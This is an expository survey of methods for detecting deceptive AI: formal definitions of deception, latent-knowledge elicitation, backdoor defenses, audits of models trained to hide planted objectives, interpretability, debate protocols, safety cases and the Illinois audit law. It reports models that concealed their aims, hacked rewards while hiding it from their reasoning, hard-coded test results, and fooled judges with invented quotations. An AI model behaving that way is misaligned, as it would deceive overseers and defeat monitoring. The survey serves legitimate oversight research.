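The best policy for S is to defend every time. A weak S scores 2 if it defends, but if it retreats, T attacks and it scores 1. T does best to attack only when S retreats, because nine defenders in ten are strong. When S is weak, all the conditions for deception hold. T doesn't attack, just as it wouldn't if it had seen that S was strong, but it would have attacked if it had seen that S was weak. T therefore falsely believes that S is strong. A weak S would retreat and score 3 if T were certain not to attack, so S defends in order to prevent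 the attack. S also does not believe that it is strong. By the behavioural test, it has no belief about its type, even though it has observed it, because it defends whether it is strong or weak.

Always defending earns S an average of 2.9 points, compared with 2.8 for the honest policy. Sahbane and colleagues trained an agent without safeguards, and it learned to deceive. They then wrote a program that checks the conditions in every possible setting of the game, so it neither misses a deception nor reports a false one. When they used the program during training to reject deceptive policies, the agent learned the best honest policy.

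For games this small, the check is a specified computation, so a developer could commit to an agent's policy and prove in zero knowledge that it passes.

### What the definition needs as input

For a language model, nearly all of the checking program's input would be missing, so somebody would have to draw the diagram, state what each party wants, choose an honest policy for comparison and list the propositions about which the model might mislead people. The program would also need data on how the model would have acted in every setting if it had observed something else. The game above has two settings, but a language model has too many possible inputs to test them all. Sahbane and colleagues acknowledge that checking every setting may become intractable and suggest sampling. But a sample gives the same kind of statistical evidence as an evaluation, and a model may detect that either is a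 test.

The definition also covers only what an agent does in the game someone has diagrammed. A model that would mislead its overseers only in circumstances missing from the diagram therefore passes the check.

The claim that nobody can formalise deception is therefore too strong. But overseers lack a procedure for extracting a model's beliefs and intentions from its billions of weights in a form to which they could apply a definition like this one.

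### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates a central part of what is missing with an imagined AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and carries out the plan whose predicted video looks best to people. Many of these plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera, while the video still looks perfect.

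To predict that video correctly, the system must have worked out what would happen to the camera, so the information is somewhere in its internal calculations. The problem is to extract it. An obvious approach is to add a *reporter*, an extra part of the network that reads those calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers can train the reporter only on scenarios that people understand well enough to label, and they have to hope that it also answers truthfully in the others.

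Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A *direct translator* puts what the system has worked out into human terms. A *human simulator* answers with what it predicts a person watching the video would believe. In the training scenarios people believe the truth, so both reporters give the same answers and get the same scores. Their answers differ only when a plan is good enough to fool people, and those are the cases where an overseer needs the reporter.

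Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse. Suppose people label 1,000 scenarios and get three wrong. The translator disagrees with those three labels, while the simulator reproduces all 1,000, so training would favour the simulator.

More cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues recommend having many independent sensors. But they don't want to rely on these sensors, because a sufficiently capable system might find plans that fool all of them at once.

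Their problem is easier than detecting deceptive goals in one respect, because it concerns plain facts about a diamond and a camera and doesn't require anyone to say what the system is trying to do or whether it is lying. A cryptographic proof still would not solve it. A developer could prove that a committed reporter, attached to a committed model, answered "yes", but the proof would be equally valid whether the reporter was a translator or a simulator.

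### Removing hidden behaviour without finding it

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious developer could hide some behaviours in a model that no efficient inspection can find, even with better tools for reading models. Shafi Goldwasser, one of the inventors of zero-knowledge proofs, has since worked on a defence that does not depend on finding these behaviours. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares it to washing one's hands, which removes any germs and does no harm if there are none.

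The idea comes from a 1980s method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts modulo 100, but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add 17 and 25, the user picks a random number, such as 40, and has the program compute 17 + 40 and 25 − 40, which should give 57 and 85. The program then adds those two results, which should give 42. All three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³), even if the program gets 17 + 25 wrong when given it directly. If the user repeats this with 101 random numbers and takes the majority answer, the chance of an error is about 1%.

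Goldwasser and colleagues apply this to a model that is accurate on average but gives answers chosen by an attacker for selected inputs. In one of their examples, a tax authority buys a fraud detector that the vendor has secretly built to approve certain people's returns. The defence works out the answer for a suspect input from the model's answers to other inputs, chosen at random, and never relies on the model's answer to the suspect input itself.

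Suppose the correct answers follow the line y = 2x + 1, and the user wants the answer for x = 3. The defence might ask the model about x = 5 and x = 9 and receive 11 and 19. The straight line through those points gives 7 at x = 3. An attacker who corrupted only the answer at 3 achieves nothing, and if the attacker corrupted a few other points, the defence will rarely pick one of them. Taking the median of many repetitions handles the cases where it does.

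They prove that the defence works for three kinds of task:

| The correct answers are close to | What the defence produces |
|---|---|
| A function with a few strong patterns, such as a shallow decision tree or a rule that depends on only a few inputs | A complete clean model |
| A linear function | A clean answer for one input at a time |
| A polynomial function | A clean answer for one input at a time |

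The guarantee holds even if the user doesn't trust the model's supplier, and the user can check the model's average accuracy on a few random examples. But the user has to assume that the task has the right structure and that the inputs follow a known distribution. The guaranteed accuracy is also lower than the supplied model's. For a linear task with 100 input variables, the basic method guarantees answers to within one unit only if the supplied model is accurate to within 1/2,000 of a unit on nearly all inputs.

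Nobody has found a similar structure in the tasks that people give language models. The right reply to "Review this contract" cannot be computed from the replies to a few random requests, as a point on a line can be computed from two others. The method also assumes that the model is wrong on only a few inputs, which fits a planted backdoor better than a general aim that slightly affects many answers. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day work in practice.

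### An audit for a planted objective

Overseers of language models rely on *alignment audits*, in which investigators search a finished model for aims its developers did not intend. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) tested how well this works by planting an aim in a model and asking auditors to find it.

The planted aim was to get high scores from *reward models*, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Marks and colleagues wrote documents about 52 fictional flaws in these programs. According to the documents, for example, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and to Python code that names variables in a style most Python programmers avoid. The researchers trained a model on the documents, then trained it to exploit 47 of the flaws. The model also exploited the other five, which had appeared only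 in the documents. This suggests that it had learned a general aim rather than 47 separate habits. The researchers also trained it not to reveal the aim when questioned.

Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model and why, without knowing how Marks and colleagues had trained it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data all discovered the aim. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and did not discover it.

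The successful teams used several methods. One was the *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks a model's internal activity into many thousands of components called features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. If the model puts chocolate in a recipe where it doesn't belong, an auditor can see which features are active and search for training documents that activate the same ones. Teams also searched the training data directly and tried to trick the model into revealing its aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes one such trick from the study: making the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. The model may then reveal things it was trained to hide only when speaking as the assistant.

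The result is good evidence that auditors can sometimes find a concealed aim, since the researchers knew the aim and could check the teams' conclusions. But the training data contained documents that nearly stated it. With a real concealed aim, the data may contain no such documents, and misalignment can even spread through lists of plain numbers. One team is also too few to establish that auditors need access to the weights or data. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a second audit game, on models that deliberately underperform in tests, in which access to the models' answers alone was again insufficient.

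Auditors who search the training data need to know that the developer handed over all of it. A cryptographically certified training record would give some assurance of that.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Human audit games are slow, and a team that knows the answer cannot play again. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models and had an AI agent audit them. They planted each of 14 behaviours in four models, one for each combination of two training methods and two ways of teaching the model not to confess. The behaviours include flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers.

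The auditing agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards. After each investigation it could offer ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits of each model with each set of tools. These are some of the average success rates:

| Tools, in addition to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
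| A second model writes varied openings for the target to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| A second model sets up conversations in which the target writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A second model writes the first words of the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering the target's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

Steering the models for honesty made the agent's results worse than no steering, because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have and the agent wasted effort on false leads. A confession is therefore weaker evidence of a fault than it looks.

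Tools that examine a model's internal activity helped with some targets. On one group of models sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in one of 16 audits by conversation alone and in eight with sparse autoencoders. It succeeded in 14 audits with another internal tool, but in 15 with each of two conversational tools. Often a tool turned up the right clue and the agent failed to use it. For example, when the agent audited models that cheat on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results, the autoencoder surfaced features related to the input and output formats of such problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles.

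The way the developers planted the behaviour affected the agent's success more than many of the differences between tools did. The agent did best on models trained on documents that described the behaviour and given the weaker training against confession, with an average success rate of 51.3% across tools. It did worst on models trained on examples of the behaviour and given the stronger training against confession, where the average was 22.2% and no tool beat plain conversation by more than about two percentage points. Marks and colleagues also planted their model's hidden aim partly through documents, so their three successful teams may have had one of the easier cases.

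Sheshadri and colleagues expect behaviours that arise by accident in ordinary training to be harder to find than planted ones, because the brief, narrow training used to plant a behaviour tends to leave a compact trace in the network. Stronger auditing agents could partly offset this difficulty.

### Reading a model's internal activity

The most direct evidence about what a model knows would come from *interpretability*, the study of how networks compute their answers. If researchers could decode a network completely, they could identify the beliefs and intentions that a formal definition needs. Two leading teams have moved away from that goal for now. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Google DeepMind's team in December 2025, announced a shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*,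 reported a similar shift at Anthropic on 3 December.

The partial methods have improved this year. Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its internal activity into readable text, and has found what it describes as a mental workspace in Claude for thoughts that do not appear in its output. Researchers study that workspace with the Jacobian lens, a technique that estimates how a small change in the middle of the network would alter its output. They use these estimates to list the concepts a model is representing partway through a calculation. For example, if someone asks for the currency of the country whose capital is Oslo, the list might include "Norway" before the model answers "krone".

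The original lens averages its estimates over many positions in a text, and some positions add mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present a version that sorts the activity into clusters and largely ignores the clusters that give poor readings. They report that it finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, but ask readers to treat the result as preliminary.

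Researchers can check such a lens on questions where they know the intermediate step. Like the labelled scenarios in the vault, those checks don't establish that the readings stay accurate when a model has information its overseers lack. The same limit applies to Claude's translations of its own activity. But researchers can use a reading, unlike a reporter's answer, to design an experiment. If a lens picks up "this is a test" before a model declines to cheat, they can suppress that concept inside the network and see whether the model then cheats, which gives stronger evidence than a label on a feature.

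Interpretability is also becoming more urgent. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so overseers can learn less from the written reasoning about how it reached an answer. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's team now concentrates on detecting misbehaviour that a model does not put into words and on tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. Tracing causes has become more urgent since AI systems attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions that their instructions prohibited.

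Lindsey also writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If that is right, an auditor who finds honest behaviour in one setting should be cautious about assuming it in another, even when the developer trained for honesty in general.

### When a sign of cheating becomes a target

Written reasoning has been one of the most useful signs for overseers, because models often state that they are about to take a shortcut. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google this year in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

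Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), says that the model used 61% fewer terms related to *reward hacking* (getting a high score without doing the task properly) over the course of training. Anyone monitoring the reasoning for such terms would have seen a great improvement. But features of the model's solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

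Combining the last two figures gives a rough estimate of how much silent hacking increased. If the model made 100 hacks in a given number of tasks at the start, about 11 of them were silent. If hacks then rose by 26%, it made 126 at the end, and about 46 of those were silent, roughly four times as many as at the start. This assumes that the suspicious features track the number of hacks, which may be only approximately true.

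A model can avoid a penalty on reasoning that mentions shortcuts by no longer taking them or by no longer mentioning them. If it only stops mentioning them, it keeps whatever reward they bring, so training may well favour that option. In a similar Google run in which the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start. Both runs were separate from Google's production models, and the penalised one was small, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other models. Google gives the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

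An overseer could ask a developer to make the same promise, and a machine can check it, because whether a training program passes the written reasoning to the scoring program is a fact about a specified computation. Certified training records could establish that fact once they cover reinforcement learning. Such a check might also have caught Google's accident. It could not rule out indirect pressure, because training that rewards a model for polished, innocent-looking answers might also make its reasoning look more innocent.

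Signs of deception inside the network could become unreliable in the same way. If a developer trained a model to suppress a "deception" feature, the model might become honest, or it might learn to represent deception differently. Developers can also create this pressure unintentionally. If they make small changes and resubmit a model each time it fails an audit, each version has another chance to pass, as with repeated evaluations, even if none of the changes affected the hidden aim.

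### How much a clean audit should change an overseer's mind

Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim. Suppose also that an audit finds such an aim 58% of the time, the best average rate in AuditBench, and never flags a harmless model. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 have a hidden aim. The audit catches 58 of them and passes the other 42, along with the 900 harmless models. After a clean audit, the chance that the model has a hidden aim is therefore 42 in 942, or about 4.5%.

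That is worth knowing, but it depends on numbers that people will dispute:

| Chance of a hidden aim before the audit | Chance that the audit would find it | Chance of a hidden aim after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 58% | 4.5% |
| 10% | 22% | 8.0% |
| 30% | 58% | 15.3% |

Two reasonable overseers can see the same clean audit result and still disagree about whether to allow the model's release. A zkSNARK with an error probability of 2⁻¹²⁸ leaves almost no room for such disagreement about the statement it proves, because even an overseer who strongly distrusted the prover at the start should accept that statement.

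Repeating the audit helps less when the misses cluster on particular behaviours, as they do in AuditBench. If each audit independently missed 42% of hidden aims, five in a row would miss only 1.3%. But using conversation alone, the agent found excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, while on one group of models it found scepticism about AI regulation in only one of 16. Five more audits with the same method would probably have missed it again. An overseer gains more by adding a different kind of evidence, such as a search of the training data by people who haven't seen the earlier results.

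Overseers can also test their auditors by secretly including models with planted aims among those they send for audit, along with some harmless models to count false accusations. AuditBench cannot be used to count false accusations because all its models have planted behaviours. The detection rate from such a test would apply to aims that somebody thought to plant. To apply it to an aim that arose unnoticed in ordinary training, an overseer would have to judge how similar the two are, and so can be only partly confident that a model has no deceptive goals.

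## Debate: proof protocols that call on human judgement

In *debate*, two AI models argue over an answer, and a person who could not have checked all of it settles the last point on which they disagree. The person's judgement takes the place of the written specification that an interactive proof would use. An overseer who cannot write down what makes an answer good may still be able to judge small parts of it. For example, nobody has an exact definition of a fair contract, but a lawyer can say whether one clause contradicts another.

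*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train models. Two models answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the model that gave the most true and useful information, and one model's gain is the other's loss. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a model does best by telling the truth, because its opponent would expose anything else. Irving and colleagues regard this as an empirical claim that may be true for some questions and judges and false for others.

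### One question as a tree of claims

Suppose model A says that there are seven prime numbers below 16. (There are six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13.) The judge can add, and can test one number at a time, but has no time to test them all. Irving and colleagues describe a debate for questions of this kind, which here would go as follows:

1. A has to split its claim in two. It says that there are four primes from 0 to 7 and three from 8 to 15.
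2. B says that the second figure is false. A splits it into one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15.
3. B disputes the range from 12 to 15. A says that there is one prime in 12–13 and one in 14–15.
4. B disputes 14–15, and A says that the prime is 15.
5. The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and A loses.

The possible splits form a tree with the 16 numbers at its tips, and the debate follows one path to one of them. For a billion numbers, the debate would take about 30 splits and one test. If A had given the right total and split it correctly, B would have had no false figure to dispute.

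Debates in ordinary language follow the same pattern. In another example from the proposal, A recommends a holiday in Alaska and B recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. A objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and B replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge can look up the delivery time without comparing every feature of the two places.

In theory, debate greatly extends what a limited judge can settle. If H is the judge's test and q the question, a single model can convince the judge by finding a statement x for which H(q, x) is true. The judge can settle any problem in the class NP this way. With an opponent, the model needs an x for which H(q, x, y) is true whatever reply y the opponent makes. If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a moderate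 amount of memory, however long it takes.

The theorem assumes that both models play perfectly and that the judge's test is always right. Perfect play can take an enormous amount of computation. To choose the right half of a range to dispute, B has to compute the number of primes in each half, which no real model could do for a long enough range.

### Human judgement as an oracle

A single prover can also convince a limited verifier of anything in PSPACE, but computations that rely on human judgement need a second model. Single-prover proofs, like the zkSNARKs described earlier, turn each step of a computation into equations, and nobody has equations for what a lawyer would say. A protocol can ask the lawyer questions but can't see the reasoning behind the answers. Computer scientists call such a source of answers an *oracle*. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) note in *Scalable AI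 Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the main theorems about single-prover proofs are false for computations that consult an oracle.

Their own protocols use competition instead of equations. In the simplest one, A writes out its whole argument, B names one step that it considers wrong, and the judge examines only that step. Suppose a procedure answers the question in T steps and may put questions of length l to a human judge. They prove that there is a debate in which:

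- the honest model does O(T log T) work, meaning at most a fixed multiple of T log T;
- the verifier does O(l log T) work;
- the human judge answers O(1) questions, a number that does not grow with T.

The honest model always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, if the verifier can cross-examine the models by questioning separate copies that cannot see each other's answers. The verifier can do this easily with language models by deleting the earlier conversation.

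This version assumes that the judge always answers the same question the same way. Since people differ, a second version treats each judgement as random, with some probability of a "yes". Small changes in these probabilities could add up over a long argument, so the theorem also assumes that if the probability of a "yes" changes by at most δ for every question, the probability of the final verdict changes by less than K × δ, for some constant K. The judge then answers O(K²) questions. The verifier accepts a true claim with probability at least 3/5 and a false one with probability at most 2/5, and repeating the debate widens the gap.

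For example, a model might review the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn, with instructions to leave out studies that have clear flaws. It excludes one study and estimates that 75% of people would call it clearly flawed. If the opponent objects, human raters judge that study, and the first model wins if the share who call it clearly flawed is close enough to 75%.

The number of questions doesn't grow with T, but it can still be very large. With K = 1, the published protocol tests the model's estimate to within 1/600 and has people judge the disputed step about 20 million times. These constants are there to make the proof work, and a practical version could use smaller ones. But even an ordinary opinion poll would need about 350,000 answers for a margin of error that narrow. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have also proved the theorem in Lean, with somewhat different constants.

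A Lean proof cannot establish that the people are right. The theorem treats whatever they would say as the truth, so if most of them would overlook a subtle statistical error, an answer containing it can win. The paper leaves open what happens when the judge is wrong about some questions. It also assumes that the models can predict human judgements very accurately, and that a person with enough time could check the whole argument.

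### Flaws that neither side can find

Writing out the whole argument can take a lot of work. For a large change to a computer program, a model would have to document every piece of code so fully that the documentation already answered any plausible criticism. A debate that splits claims as it goes, like the one about primes, avoids this work but suffers from the *obfuscated arguments problem*. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) credit the problem to the researcher Beth Barnes, who described it in 2020, and explain it with an example from cryptography.

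Suppose two models debate whether a 600-digit number is prime. The number is the product of two large secret primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but no publicly known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. Model A argues that it is prime by dividing the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claiming that each range contains no factor. The test implies that one of these ten claims is false, but neither model can tell which. If model B guesses, A divides the chosen range into ten again. After six rounds, B has only a one-in-a-million chance of having picked the range that contains the factor every time.

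A judge could run the quick test in this case, but most arguments have no such test. Arguments of this kind also arose unplanned in earlier debate experiments.

The 2025 paper removes the requirement that B find the flaw. In *prover-estimator debate*, A splits its claim into a few subclaims and B estimates how likely each is to be true. A then chooses one subclaim and says whether B's estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge. A then gains the size of B's error if it named the right direction and loses that amount otherwise. In earlier rounds, the score depends on whether B's new estimates are consistent with its previous one.

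Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither model can identify it. B gives each a 90% chance of being true. A chooses one and challenges B's estimate as too low. If a person judges that subclaim, A gains 0.1 with probability 0.9 and loses 0.9 with probability 0.1, so on average it gains nothing and no longer benefits from hiding the flaw.

### Stability and the theorem

B could also use low estimates to defeat a correct argument, so the protocol works only for arguments that are not too sensitive to any one part. An argument is *ρ-stable* if its conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε whenever each subclaim is answered wrongly with probability at most ε.

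Suppose six of nine studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion follows the majority. Overturning it takes at least two errors among those six. The expected number of errors among them is at most 6ε, so the chance of two or more is at most 3ε, and ρ is 3. In a chain of nine steps that must all be right, a single error can overturn the conclusion, and ρ is 9. Training needs on the order of ρᵈ debates to get a useful signal, where d is the number of rounds. With four rounds, ρᵈ is 81 for the studies and 6,561 for the chain.

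The theorem has two parts:

- If A knows the answers to its subclaims and its argument is ρ-stable, honest play earns it an expected payoff of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on nearly all questions, whatever B does.
- Whatever strategy A uses, some B can hold A's average payoff to at most c/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η, where c is the share of questions that A answers correctly and η is a small margin.

A model that is right 70% of the time can therefore count on little more than 70% of the payoff guaranteed for honest play. Training that raises A's payoff towards the guaranteed level also pushes A towards correct answers. B needs more computation than A, and the bound includes a factor of 2³𐞥, where q is the number of subclaims in each split. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

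Correct arguments can lose if they are less stable than the protocol requires. A typical example is a mathematical proof in which every line matters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having models prove such claims in Lean and debate only the rest. The second part of the theorem does not need stability, so the protocol errs towards rejecting good arguments rather than accepting bad ones.

Unlike the soundness of a zkSNARK, this guarantee concerns average payoffs over many questions, so a judge cannot conclude from one debate that the answer is right. An early version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers found and fixed the error, and they are now co-authors on the July 2026 version.

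### Doing without the opponent

Debate relies on two models of similar ability, at least one of which has good reason to be truthful. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) consider this unrealistic and show in *How to Avoid Debate* that one prover is sometimes enough. Their method works if the conclusion is *robust*, meaning it would stay the same if a small share of the human judgements were different. The prover supplies the judgements its argument relies on, and the verifier checks a sample. As with spot checks on a model's answers, a few hundred checks are enough if the conclusion would still hold when 1% of the judgements are wrong, provided the prover cannot change its list during the checks.

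Without some such structure, the task is impossible in general. Chen and colleagues cite a proof of this by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan. The idea is that if each of a thousand unpredictable judgements could reverse the conclusion, the verifier has to repeat them all.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) tests another method with one prover. The verifier repeatedly returns the prover to a saved state and asks it a different question. In the largest of the paper's small-scale experiments, the prover did about 60 times as much computation as a direct evaluation would have taken.

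Debate also lacks some of the secrecy that cryptographic proofs offer. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) proves that a debate cannot in general keep the prover's witness hidden if the honest opponent has limited computing power. A developer may therefore have to disclose part of its evidence to win a debate.

### Experiments with human and AI judges

The theorems assume that judges give useful answers, which only experiments can test. In October 2026, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, reported five experiments with 507 people. In the main one, each participant chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technical subject, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. In a comparison group, a single model argued for one of the statements, which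 was sometimes the false one, and participants could question it. The team also tried AI models as judges:

| Judge | Right before | Right after | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| People, after hearing one side | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, after a debate | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
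| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma 3 4B, after a debate | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

The result for people is encouraging but modest. Guessing between two options gives 50%, and the debate group started below that, so even random second answers would probably have raised its score. The percentages imply groups of roughly 90 and 80 people, too few to rule out chance as the cause of the nine-point difference in their final scores. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate among themselves did not help.

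Most of the AI judges had less to gain because they already knew most of the answers. Still, the fall for Gemma, a small model, is a reason to be wary of replacing human judges with cheap automated ones. In panels of copies of one AI model, judges in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones.

Debate may be more useful in training than for settling single questions. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. Without an opponent, the model learned to fool the judge by inserting text that impersonated the judge or a critic, and by 60% of the way through training it did so in almost every answer. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic rewarded for convincing the judge that solutions were wrong, accuracy peaked at 74.7%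 and stayed near that level. With an answer checker instead of a judge, accuracy reached 77.3%.

The critic also learned to fool the judge. In preliminary runs without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing at great length. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this, but when the team weakened the judge further, the critic invented quotations and the judge often believed them. Kenton and colleagues think fooling the judge is probably the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the players. They could measure this only because mathematics problems have known answers. A developer who trained a model to draft contracts would have no known answers to check against.

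The judge also needs a competent critic. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of a stronger and a weaker model on programming and logic problems. Debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points for three pairs, compared with hearing only from the model that proposed the answer, and made no measurable difference for the other two. It helped where the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. One good criticism gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. With only five pairs tested, this explanation of when debate helps is tentative.

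Earlier results were similarly mixed. In 2018, Irving and colleagues had a program, acting as the judge, identify handwritten digits from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters chose the pixels, but the debaters could not misrepresent a pixel's value. Later experiments mostly found that debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text the judge couldn't see. The gains were smaller or absent when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

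### The assumptions in a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. The agent works in a sealed data centre for perhaps 12 hours at a time and delivers a research paper, and staff then reset the data centre. The developer would have to defend four claims:

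| Claim | What could make it false |
|---|---|
| Training has taught the models to debate well | A model avoids trying certain strategies so that training cannot reinforce them |
| Models that debate well give correct answers nearly all the time | Judges share a bias, or false arguments contain flaws that nobody can find |
| The error rate stays low in use | The agent meets new situations, or behaved well only during training |
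| The remaining errors cannot cause serious harm | A few actions are enough to do lasting damage |

The first claim is the most relevant to deceptive goals. Buhl and colleagues argue that the developer only needs to show that the model is not passing up rewards it could have earned, because it is then probably playing the game as well as it can. The developer does not, on this argument, have to define scheming or look for it. This problem is better defined than detecting deception, but they don't yet know how to solve it reliably. The critics that learned to bluff weak judges are also evidence that the second claim can fail.

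For the third claim, the developer would keep running debates about the agent's actions and retraining it while it is in use. The fourth claim depends on the setting. Suppose the agent takes 2,000 actions in a run and 1% of them, or 20, are bad. The developer could tolerate that error rate if effective sabotage took 100 bad actions, but not if leaking one password were enough. Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that each error is as harmful as it could be, and conclude that the whole argument is not strong with current techniques.

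### What surviving a challenge certifies

Models can give much stronger guarantees where a specification exists. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum train a model to prove each of its answers to a fixed verifier. For example, a model that says the greatest common divisor of 84 and 36 is 12 could add that 12 = 84 − 2 × 36. The verifier checks this equation and confirms that 12 divides both numbers. Any common divisor of 84 and 36 must also divide 12, so none can be larger than 12.

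Such a verifier is sound against every prover. The model may still fail to prove some correct answers, and training improves only its average success. But people have to write the verifier by hand, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* and *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) both point out, and nobody has written one that checks whether a contract is fair.

Debate can handle that question, but a win means only that one judge accepted the answer after hearing one opponent's objections. Cryptography could certify which models debated, what they wrote and how the raters voted, but an overseer would still have to decide whether the opponent was capable enough to find a flaw in the answer and whether the raters would have recognised the flaw.

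A model that always debates honestly may still have aims its overseers would reject. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) studies hidden objectives that a model can pursue without breaking the rules of its task. Suppose an overseer regularly asks a model to choose between suppliers, and two of them are often equally good. The model could always recommend the one that serves its hidden aim and give only true reasons, so its opponent would have no false statement to refute.

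## An annual safety audit, task by task

An overseer making a decision about a developer will rarely rely on just one of these methods. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. We can use the law's text to go through an audit task by task and see where a proof could help.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records votes of 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate. The audit requirement applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The Act concerns *catastrophic risk*, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must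 involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading the control of its developer or user.

### What the auditor examines

Each of these developers must publish and comply with a *frontier AI framework* that describes how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the security of unreleased weights and the company's internal use of its models. When the developer releases a new model, it must also publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and their results.

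The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with these duties. Since the developer writes its own framework, it also writes much of the audit's specification. If the developer commits to running a particular biology test before every release, the auditor can look for the results, but if the commitment is to "appropriate testing", the auditor first has to decide what would be appropriate.

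The Act gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises without taking notes or making copies. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment must not depend on the findings.

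The auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material deviations, assess the company's internal controls and explain what kind of information the auditor reviewed. The lead auditor must sign it, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general are also entitled only to a redacted copy. A developer that violates its own framework or skips the audit faces a fine of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the first fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue.

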